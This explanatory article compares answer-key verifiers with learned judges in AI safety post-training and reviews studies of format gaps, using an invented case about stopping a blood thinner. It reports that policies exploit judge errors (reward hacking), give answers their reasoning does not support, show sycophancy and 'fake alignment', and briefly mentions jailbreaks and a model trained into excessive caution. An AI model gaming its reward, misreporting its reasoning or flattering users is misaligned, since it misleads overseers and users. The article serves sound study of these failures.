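# Multiple-choice checks and learned judges in AI safety training: unequal feedback and its effect on consistency

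## What are the two kinds of feedback, and why is one more reliable?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in a later stage called post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training concerned with harm. It covers what the model should refuse, what it should warn about, and how it should answer someone who could get hurt by acting on the reply.

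In much of post-training, a scoring procedure gives feedback on each of the model's responses as a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the task has a known answer, as a multiple-choice question does, the scoring procedure can be a few lines of code that compare the model's choice with an answer key. Free text has no answer key, so developers usually use a second neural network to grade it, and the model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes (reward hacking). The code errs less often in what it checks than the network does, but it checks much less. The clearest error counts come from general post-training, mostly on mathematics, so they apply to safety training only by analogy.

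### One case, asked twice

Take a traveller on a prescribed blood thinner, a drug that lowers the risk of clots, who wonders whether to stop it before a trip without telling a doctor. Stopping can be dangerous, because the risk that led to the prescription returns. (The case is invented for illustration, and so are the scores attached to it further on.) A developer can put it to a model as a four-option question:

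> A traveller takes a prescribed blood thinner and wants to stop before a trip without telling her doctor. What should she do?
>
> A. Stop two days before departure and restart after the trip.
>
> B. Keep taking it as prescribed, and speak to the prescriber before changing anything.
>
> C. Take half the dose until the trip is over.
>
> D. Replace it with aspirin while away.

The correct answer is B. A user might also present the same case in a message: "I fly on Friday and I'm on a blood thinner. I'd rather not take it while I'm away, and I don't want to bother my doctor. Can I just stop?" The model then has to write an open-ended reply, which has no single correct version. A good reply could be two sentences long or ten.

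### Preference pairs and learned judges

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then have this model write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For the traveller's request, $y_w$ might explain why stopping is risky and urge the traveller to call the prescriber before Friday, while $y_l$ gives a schedule for skipping doses.

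Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of response $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the careful reply has a reward of 3 and the timetable a reward of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 88% that a labeller will pick the careful reply.

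A reward model is a network that computes $r$. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change it, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A reward of 3 therefore means that the network ranks a reply above one it scores at 1 for the same prompt, not that the reply is safe.

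An LLM judge does the same job using a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to read the request and the reply and give a mark. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to give an integer from 0 to 9, under instructions that stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. For the training reward, they averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. Reward models and LLM judges differ in form, but both produce their verdicts from fitted weights, and the term "learned judge" covers both.

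### Reinforcement learning against a judge

In reinforcement learning, the model in training generates responses, collects a reward for each and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. The field calls this model the policy and writes it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training against a learned judge maximises

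$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the judge, with weights $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training prompts and the responses the policy writes. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model at the start of reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

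The penalty is there largely because the reward model learns from a limited set of responses and is accurate only on text that resembles them. If the policy's outputs drift far from those responses, the rewards mean little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the penalty at every token (a word or fragment of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Some later work has dropped the penalty. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero after finding no gain from it, and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also ran their experiments without it in *Where and What to Reward?*.

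### Reinforcement learning against a verifier

A verifier puts a fixed rule in the judge's place. Yin and colleagues write the reward as

$$r_{\mathrm{ver}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that a program extracts from the response, $a(x)$ is the reference answer stored with the prompt, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it fails. The sign $\equiv$ stands for equivalence, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. For a multiple-choice item the whole thing shrinks to 1[answer = key].

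*Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe for open models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, which covered school and competition mathematics and writing tasks where code can check whether the response followed the instructions. Correct responses received a reward of 10 and all others received 0, with the KL penalty still applied.

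### Scoring the two versions of the case

A reward by itself does not say how hard to push the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now common way to settle that, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, the scorer returns rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and response $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

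The numerator compares the response's reward with the group's average, dividing by the standard deviation (std) puts groups with wide and narrow spreads on one scale, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes every token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The rewards can come from either source, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same computation for a reward model and for a single verifiable reward.

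Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the four-option question, each with reasoning that ends in a letter. The code extracts the letter, compares it with B and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Six responses end in B and two in A. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each B response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each A response gets −1.73. If all eight had ended in B, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question at that step. The code checks only the letter, but the same advantage also applies to the reasoning.

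On the open request, suppose the policy writes four replies and an LLM judge marks them from 0 to 9.

| Reply to the traveller | Judge's mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk, advises against stopping alone, suggests what to ask the prescriber | 7 | +0.65 |
| Gives the same advice in one curt sentence | 5 | 0.00 |
| Long, warm and well organised; sets out a timetable for skipping doses, then mentions doctors in the last line | 8 | +0.97 |
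| "Sure, just stop on Wednesday" | 0 | −1.62 |

A pharmacist would rank the first reply highest and the third near the bottom. This judge marked the bluntly dangerous reply correctly but overrated the politely dangerous one because it was polished. The update therefore makes the timetable more likely and favors it more strongly than the safe answer. The GRPO formula cannot detect the mistake because its only inputs are the four marks.

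### Direct preference optimisation

The third method does without a judge during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective above and note that its best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the reference policy and raise the probability of each response according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1, and in practice it is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

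$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the preference pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Each fraction measures how much training has changed a response's probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and $\beta$ again controls how close the policy stays to its reference. At the first step the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss equals $\log 2$. Each update then raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

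DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning against a reward model. In a comparison reported in *Tulu 3*, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine and scored slightly better, while reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two. DPO still depends on feedback, but the feedback comes earlier, when a person, a learned judge or a rule decides which reply in each pair is $y_w$. If a judge that favours polish labels the traveller's replies, the timetable goes into the data as the preferred response, and DPO will train the model to favour it.

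### Reliability and validity

A feedback signal's reliability is easily confused with its validity. Reliability is how rarely the signal is wrong about what it directly checks, and validity is how closely what it checks reflects the behaviour one cares about. Both terms come from psychological measurement, where researchers use questionnaires to assess traits they cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the distinction to tests of language models. It counts annotator mistakes and leaked test items as reliability problems, and treats whether a benchmark measures the ability in its title as a separate question. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in validity.

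For reliability there are numbers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe any pass-or-fail scorer by two rates. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ the share of right responses that it rejects. If $R^*$ is the reward a perfect scorer would give (1 or 0) and $\tilde{R}$ the reward the policy in fact receives, then

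$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^*$$

The factor $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$ is how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one, on average. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a coin toss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives error rates from Cai and colleagues' work for two scorers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The factor is therefore about 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the language model.

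This is one comparison on one mathematical test set, and learned judges vary a good deal. Gupta and Joshi also list a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The formula assumes that errors occur at random whatever the response contains, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that certain phrases make real verifiers more likely to accept wrong answers. Even so, the comparison probably makes learned judges look more reliable than they are. A mathematical problem has a reference answer, which a judge can compare with the response and researchers can use to count the judge's mistakes, but the traveller's open request has none. Liu and colleagues, working on open-ended prompts, had to measure their judges by agreement with a larger language model that they treated as the gold standard, and that model can be wrong too.

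*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule checkers and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that on average they recognised only 86% of correct answers. They missed correct answers written in equivalent forms, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". This is much less likely with a multiple-choice letter. The code can still fail if a response says "the second option" or names two letters, but whoever controls the prompt can largely prevent that by asking for the letter in a fixed place. The verifier should therefore be close to perfect at the narrow task of checking whether the policy chose B.

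The answer key gives a highly reliable signal, but its validity is doubtful. The developer cares about what the model will tell a traveller who wants to stop and has asked not to involve a doctor. A model can recognise option B in a list but fail to volunteer B's advice to someone who would prefer not to hear it. This is one cause of a format gap, which is a difference in measured safety between the two versions of the same item.

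The learned judge has the opposite strength and weakness. When asked whether a reply would be safe to act on, it examines the text that the traveller would read. It therefore checks almost exactly what matters, but its verdict is often wrong. A panel of pharmacists reading every reply would come close to providing both a reliable verdict and a relevant check, but the largest of the runs with detailed settings in *Tulu 3* went through 400,000 responses, too many for a panel to read. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar line between errors in a verdict and errors in the choice of what to grade, and observe that a better judge repairs only the first. Neither kind of feedback measures whether the model's multiple-choice answers match what it writes, so a developer who wants them to match has to train for that separately, with a consistency objective.

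### Faulty keys and checkable prose

The difference in reliability between the two kinds of feedback is one of degree, because the people who write answer keys make mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. Of the virology questions sampled, 57% contained errors, and 33% had a wrong answer in the key. A verifier with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time the question comes up, and penalises the policy for answering correctly.

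Some answer keys record earlier judgements. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) converts preference pairs into multiple-choice items. The policy sees a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses in random order, chooses which is better, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the preferred one. Checking the choice against the key is as mechanical as in arithmetic, but the key is just the original preference label, including any errors the labeller made.

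Code can also check many properties of free text. *VerIF* (2025) has a language model write short programs that check whether a response stays under 800 words or contains a required phrase. *LIFT* (2026) uses code to check a text's language, its section headings and how often a given word occurs, and uses a language model to judge requirements such as whether a passage includes Python code that computes reaction rates.

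A developer could add a rule of this kind to the traveller's case and require the word "doctor" in every reply. The rule would almost always detect the word correctly, but it would also pass "You can stop on Wednesday without telling your doctor". Policies learn to satisfy such checks while their writing gets worse. *Tulu 3* documents over-optimisation on its own prompts with code-checked constraints, where no learned judge supplied the reward.

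## What does a correct multiple-choice answer show about a model's safety?

If the policy picks B for the traveller, the verifier returns a 1. This does not show that the model would also talk a real traveller out of stopping the drug alone, as a developer would like it to. The policy may have picked B for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if it can identify B as the right answer, it may write something quite different when it has no options to choose from.

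### Right letters for the wrong reasons

A policy that knows nothing about blood thinners still picks B a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions in a four-option test and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so a score of 70% means that it knew about 60% of the answers. An evaluator can apply this correction to a whole test. A verifier in training scores responses one at a time, and a lucky guess earns the full reward. If the policy guesses in all eight responses of a GRPO group, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them ends in B ($1 - 0.75^8$). When exactly two do, each receives an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes their reasoning more likely along with the letter, however bad the reasoning was.

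After enough passes over the same item, the policy can learn to associate its wording with answer B without learning anything about the drug. Pretraining can have the same effect if the training documents included the test items.

Language models also tend to favour certain option labels, so they may change their answer when the options are reordered. They can also sometimes find the right option without reading the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on both problems. A model could easily answer the traveller's item from the options alone, because B is the longest and the only one that mentions a prescriber. A developer could ask the question four times, with the correct option under a different letter each time, and require four correct answers. A model that always answers B would then fail, and one that guesses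 at random would pass only 0.4% of the time. A model that has learned to pick the most cautious-sounding option would still pass, because the cautious wording moves with the option.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found errors in the key to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where an expert can at least look up the right answer. A safety test's key often records someone's opinion about which reply is better, which is harder to check.

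### Reasoning that supports a different answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a letter, and the letter may not match the reasoning. On the traveller's question, a model might argue that half the dose is a sensible compromise, which is option C, but then answer B and still score 1.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured how often this happens in general post-training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, on image-based problems, with a rule to check the final answer. They then used a judge model to identify which conclusion the reasoning in each test response supported and compare it with the answer given. The 2,500 test items came from five benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning, none about safety. Of these items, 1,990 were multiple-choice. The results on the multiple-choice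 items were as follows.

| | Before training | Verifier only | Verifier plus ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 51.76% | 55.83% | 58.74% |
| Reasoning and answer disagree | 5.88% | 20.40% | 3.12% |
| Correct answer that the reasoning does not support | 2.36% | 6.98% | 1.36% |

Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy by about four points, but the share of answers that were correct without being supported by the model's reasoning rose by more than that. The share that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning therefore fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%. Typically, the model reached one answer in its reasoning and then gave the letter of another, or picked the option nearest to its result. The reward probably encourages this, because a model whose result is not among the options gets no reward for reporting it, but a guessed letter will sometimes be right. The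 options are not the whole cause, though, because the disagreement rate also rose, from 1.76% to 14.71%, on the other 510 items, which asked for a short answer with no options.

The alternative reward in the last column still gives wrong answers nothing, but it separates the correct ones. A language model reads all the responses to a prompt that passed the verifier, side by side, and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses passed, response $i$ gets a raw score of

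$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

where $b_i$ is the number of passing responses ranked below it and $c_i$ is the number tied with it. Subtracting the average raw score of the passing responses leaves a bonus or penalty of at most 0.5, which goes on top of the verifier's 1. Suppose four responses to the traveller's question end in B. One explains the clotting risk well, two are thin but sound, and one argues for half the dose. Their raw scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Every response that ends in B still earns more than one that ends in A, but the self-contradicting response now earns the least of the four.

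A judge model ranked the responses in training, and a judge also decided which test responses counted as inconsistent, so part of the improvement could come from the policy learning to write in a way that such judges rate as consistent. Jia and colleagues checked cases by hand and found that the test judge flagged some sound responses as inconsistent, either because the content of the options appeared only in the image, which the judge had no access to, or because the model corrected an early answer in very few words. Options shown only in the image would inflate all three columns about equally, so they cannot easily explain the jump to 20%. Brief corrections might explain some of it, if training made them more common.

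A verifier allows this kind of mismatch but does not always produce it, and how much the disagreement grows also depends on the run and the data. In a separate verifier-only run on the same kind of image-based problems, the disagreement rate across all items rose only from 5.04% to 8.24%. When Jia and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of plain-text arithmetic word problems, the rate fell to 3.44%.

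### The same question without the options

Even when a model's reasoning agrees with the letter it picks, the model has only chosen among replies that someone else wrote. To find out whether it would write a safe reply itself, researchers ask the same question with and without answer options. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Fake Alignment* after noticing that models averaged about 95% on common open-ended safety tests but only 78% on multiple-choice ones. Because those tests used different questions, they wrote their own set in both formats.

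Their questions covered fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue, and the reported percentages imply 75 questions in all. The correct options came from a model with good safety training, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. To produce the wrong options, they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. People then checked and edited the results. For a request to insult millennials, for example, the correct option is a refusal and the wrong option is a response that complies.

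Wang and colleagues gave 14 chat models safety questions in both open and multiple-choice formats. On average, 95% of the open answers were safe, but the models passed only 51% of the multiple-choice versions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% on the open questions and 96% on multiple choice, while Baichuan2-13B scored 100% and 45%, and MOSS-SFT scored 95% and 11%. On 100 science questions asked in both formats, the averages were much closer, at 82% for open answers and 76% for multiple choice. The researchers concluded that the models could handle multiple choice well enough. In their view, safety training had taught the models how to sound when answering a sensitive question but not which content is safe, which they called fake alignment.

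However, the multiple-choice side of the comparison was harder. Wang and colleagues asked each safety question several times with the options in different positions, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right answer every time. They describe no such rule for the science questions. A model that tends to choose the same position when unsure would fail the safety questions under this rule but still get some science questions right. Scores as low as MOSS-SFT's may therefore reflect this habit as much as a poor grasp of safety.

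A model could also have passed by picking the apology, because the correct option begins with "I'm sorry" in all five examples that Wang and colleagues print. It is surprising that so many models failed anyway.

Average scores cannot show whether a model fails the same questions in both formats, so Wang and colleagues also compared the verdicts question by question. Let $S_{O,i}$ be 1 if the open answer to question $i$ is safe and 0 otherwise, and let $S_{M,i}$ be 1 if the model passes the multiple-choice version. Over $n$ questions, the Consistency Score (CS) and the Consistent Safety Score (CSS) are

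$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S_{O,i} = S_{M,i}]$$

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{O,i}\,S_{M,i}$$

CS is the share of questions on which the two verdicts agree, and CSS is the share on which both are safe. Wang and colleagues use a longer formula for CSS that gives the same value. If a model passes six of ten questions in both formats, passes three only in open form and fails one in both, its CS is 0.7 and its CSS is 0.6. A model that fails every question in both formats has a CS of 1 and a CSS of 0, so CS alone doesn't show whether a model is safe.

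CSS cannot exceed the lower of the two format scores. Baichuan2-7B gave safe open answers 97% of the time and passed 20% of the multiple-choice items, so its CSS must be between 17% and 20%. When nearly all the open answers are safe, as they were for most of these models, CSS is almost the same as the multiple-choice score. Wang and colleagues present CSS as a corrected estimate of a model's safety, which assumes that failing a multiple-choice item is a real safety failure.

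In one test, they also fine-tuned ChatGLM2 and MOSS-SFT to give the text of the correct options as open answers to the test questions. Both models then answered every open question safely, but ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%, and MOSS-SFT's fell from 11% to 7%. Memorising safe answers to these questions did little to help the models recognise the same answers in a list.

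In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned five models on multiple-choice items built the same way from a different set of more than 900 questions. This time CSS on the original test rose to roughly 80% or higher, with ChatGLM2 gaining 69 points. The five models had started with open scores between 85% and 99%, so most of the gain must have come from their multiple-choice scores. A model that had only learned to choose the apology would show much the same gain. These scores cannot show whether training on multiple-choice data makes a model's own writing safer.

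### Matched items on newer models

Those models date from 2023, but the gap persists in newer ones. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which changing the format moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points on the same items. That study is mainly about the software that developers wrap around a model, and the format comparison was a smaller experiment within it. Five models answered 220 items in both formats. Of these, 70 tested sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses), 60 tested social bias, 30 covered common misconceptions, and 60 were factual questions that served as controls.

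Each model answered each version twice, giving 4,400 responses. It answered once directly and once through four calls, where three each answered the full question and the fourth combined their answers. Code checked the multiple-choice letters against the key. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open answers, with separate instructions for each benchmark. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as safe.

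| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, open | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| All five | 94.3 | 99.2 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

The bias figures come from the latest version of the study, which reports a multiple-choice score of 94.3%, up from 83.0% in earlier versions. The open-ended score was 99.2% in every version, so the gap shrank from 16.2 points to 4.8 solely because of the change in the multiple-choice score, which is graded by code.

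It also undercut the original explanation. Many bias items describe a situation without giving enough information to answer the question, and the safe response is to say so. The earlier versions traced 76% of the gap to these items and argued that multiple choice made it harder for models to express uncertainty. In the latest version, these items account for only 21% of the gap. Most of it comes from items where the passage contains the answer but the models chose the wrong letter.

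On sycophancy the gap is larger and varies much more between models. Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 2 scored more than 30 points higher in open form, while GPT-5.2 gained only 3. The top model also changes with the format, with GPT-5.2 first on multiple choice and Opus 4.6 first on open answers. The multiple-choice items set the user's view beside an independent one, so random guessing would score about 50%. Four of the five models scored below that, which means they leaned towards the user's view rather than guessing. Models may do worse on multiple choice because it shows them the flattering answer, while in open form they have to come up with it themselves, but the experiment did not test this.

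These totals also limit how much a correct letter can reveal. Opus 4.6 chose the independent option 42.1% of the time and wrote an independent answer 75.0% of the time. The share of paired responses that were independent in both formats must therefore be at least 17.1% (42.1 + 75.0 − 100) and at most 42.1%. Given a correct letter, the chance that the matching open answer was also independent could be anything from 41% to 100%. A question-by-question count such as CSS would give the exact figure. On bias, the letter reveals little about the open answer, because almost all of the open answers were safe. Even when the models chose the wrong letter, at least 85% of the matching open answers were safe.

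The study's main experiment also shows the influence of the answer options. In one arrangement, the model broke each question into parts and sent them to separate calls, which almost never received the options. A final call, which did have the options, then picked a letter. Accuracy on the misconception items fell by 19 points. When the researchers added the options to every call, four of the five models they retested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses on bias and misconceptions, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Yet when models answered the misconception questions in open form, with no options, they scored 5.7 points higher than on multiple choice. Removing the options can apparently help or hurt, depending on whether the model must finally pick a letter or write its own answer.

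### Why a forced letter suppresses refusal

One of the four options gives the traveller the advice they need, but for some questions the safe response is to decline, and the usual multiple-choice item doesn't offer that option. Epifantsev and colleagues studied this case with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators treat a high score on WMDP as a warning that the model has dangerous knowledge, and some treat a low score as a sign of safety.

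The researchers gave the questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in the original multiple-choice form and with the options removed. They sampled ten open answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen. Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers and Qwen in about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on the questions that Llama declined in most of its open attempts. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on questions they never refused. A correct letter therefore did not indicate whether the model would decline the same question from a user.

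To find out why, the researchers used a technique called the tuned lens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the tuned lens estimates, at each layer, which word the model will produce next. On open questions that Llama tended to refuse, the opening word of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11 onwards. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal word stayed close to zero throughout. Qwen showed the same pattern at later layers.

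They also measured how closely Llama's internal activations lined up with a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones. For hazardous questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the score of about 0.03 for harmless prompts.

The researchers also tested for a causal link by switching off the ten attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little, so the effect is specific to those ten heads. However, it is small and did not appear in Qwen.

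The answer options mattered less than the instruction that comes with them. On questions that Llama usually refused, the refusal word still had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but no instruction on how to reply. Telling the model to answer with a single letter cut this to about 0.05. Evaluators add that instruction so that code can score the result, but it suppresses the behaviour that a safety evaluator would want to observe. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that such scores measure knowledge, and recommend reporting them alongside open-ended results. Their findings fit earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which would allow a model to recognise a harmful request and still comply.

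Restricting the reply may also affect bias scores. In a small follow-up to the 2026 format study, researchers told GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to commit to an answer in open form on 20 model-item pairs. Twelve of the answers were safe, compared with 15 on multiple choice and all 20 when the models could answer freely. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers chose these cases based on their earlier results and some replies ignored the instruction.

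### How much of the gap comes from the grader?

On most of the safety tests above, models look safer on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. The worry about the traveller was the opposite, that a model would recognise option B but fail to say it. The factual controls in the 2026 study do fit that worry. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the five models got 85.4% right with options and 76.2% without, and each did better with options. Part of this gap came from careless conversion, since three of the open questions still referred to the missing options. Among questions the models answered directly, dropping those three reduced the advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

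Recognising a fact is probably easier than recalling it. The traveller's request requires the model to recall the danger of stopping and mention it, under social pressure from someone who would rather not involve a doctor. The benchmark results suggest opposite effects for these two demands, so they cannot predict which version of the traveller's question a given model would handle better.

Scoring also complicates the comparison, because code marked the letters while a language model marked the open answers. This was true both in the 2026 study and in the work of Wang and colleagues, where the judge was GPT-4. A lenient judge would make open answers look safer even if the model behaved identically in both formats. The MMLU result suggests that Gemini 3 Flash was not lenient about everything, but a judge can be strict about facts and still be lenient about bias. Another control, ten questions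 about how AI models work, showed a gap of only −1.0 points. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15, so this result does not rule out substantial leniency.

The other checks on the judge are limited. A language model audited 30 of the open bias answers and found none that the judge had marked too generously. GPT-5.2 re-marked 200 responses and agreed with 90% of the usable verdicts, but those responses came from the main experiment, not the comparison of formats. The study describes blind re-marking by people as the stronger check.

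A slightly lenient judge could account for the whole 4.8-point gap on bias. The 19.6-point gap on sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because the judge would have had to pass about one open answer in five by mistake, and do so far more often for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.2, whose score barely moved. That could happen if the judge favours the way some models write, but most of the gap seems more likely to come from a real difference in behaviour.

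The code is also sometimes wrong, in two cases by more than the bias gap itself. In tests of agent software in the same study, a script that looked for a single capital letter mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer, which produced a 48-point difference between two products. The difference fell to 15 points once the researchers fixed the script. Llama 4 tends to reason before it answers, and its score on one set of bias items rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the code took the last letter in the response instead of an earlier one.

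This makes it hard to correct a multiple-choice score for the format. The average sycophancy gap in the 2026 study was 20 points, but adding 20 points to every model's score would put GPT-5.2 about 17 points too high and Opus 4.6 about 13 points too low, even if the judge had made no mistakes. To know what a model will write to the traveller, a developer has to collect open answers from that model and find a way to grade them.

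## How do models exploit a learned judge?

A learned judge that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for grading a finished model's replies. Training requires a more reliable judge, because the judge's scores shape what the policy writes next, and the policy drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. This happens even if the policy has no information about the judge. Most of the evidence comes from general post-training and mathematics, but in the most striking case the model ended up behaving as if it had been given too much safety training.

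### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose 5% of the policy's replies to the traveller on a blood thinner are polished timetables for skipping doses, and the judge gives these the top mark of 9 and everything else a lower one. A developer who takes one reply at random gets a timetable one time in twenty. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest mark. The kept reply is a timetable whenever at least one of the $n$ is, and the probability of that is

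$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This comes to 19% for four replies, 56% for sixteen and 96% for sixty-four. The judge still misjudges only one reply in twenty, but keeping the reply with the highest mark selects exactly those misjudged replies.

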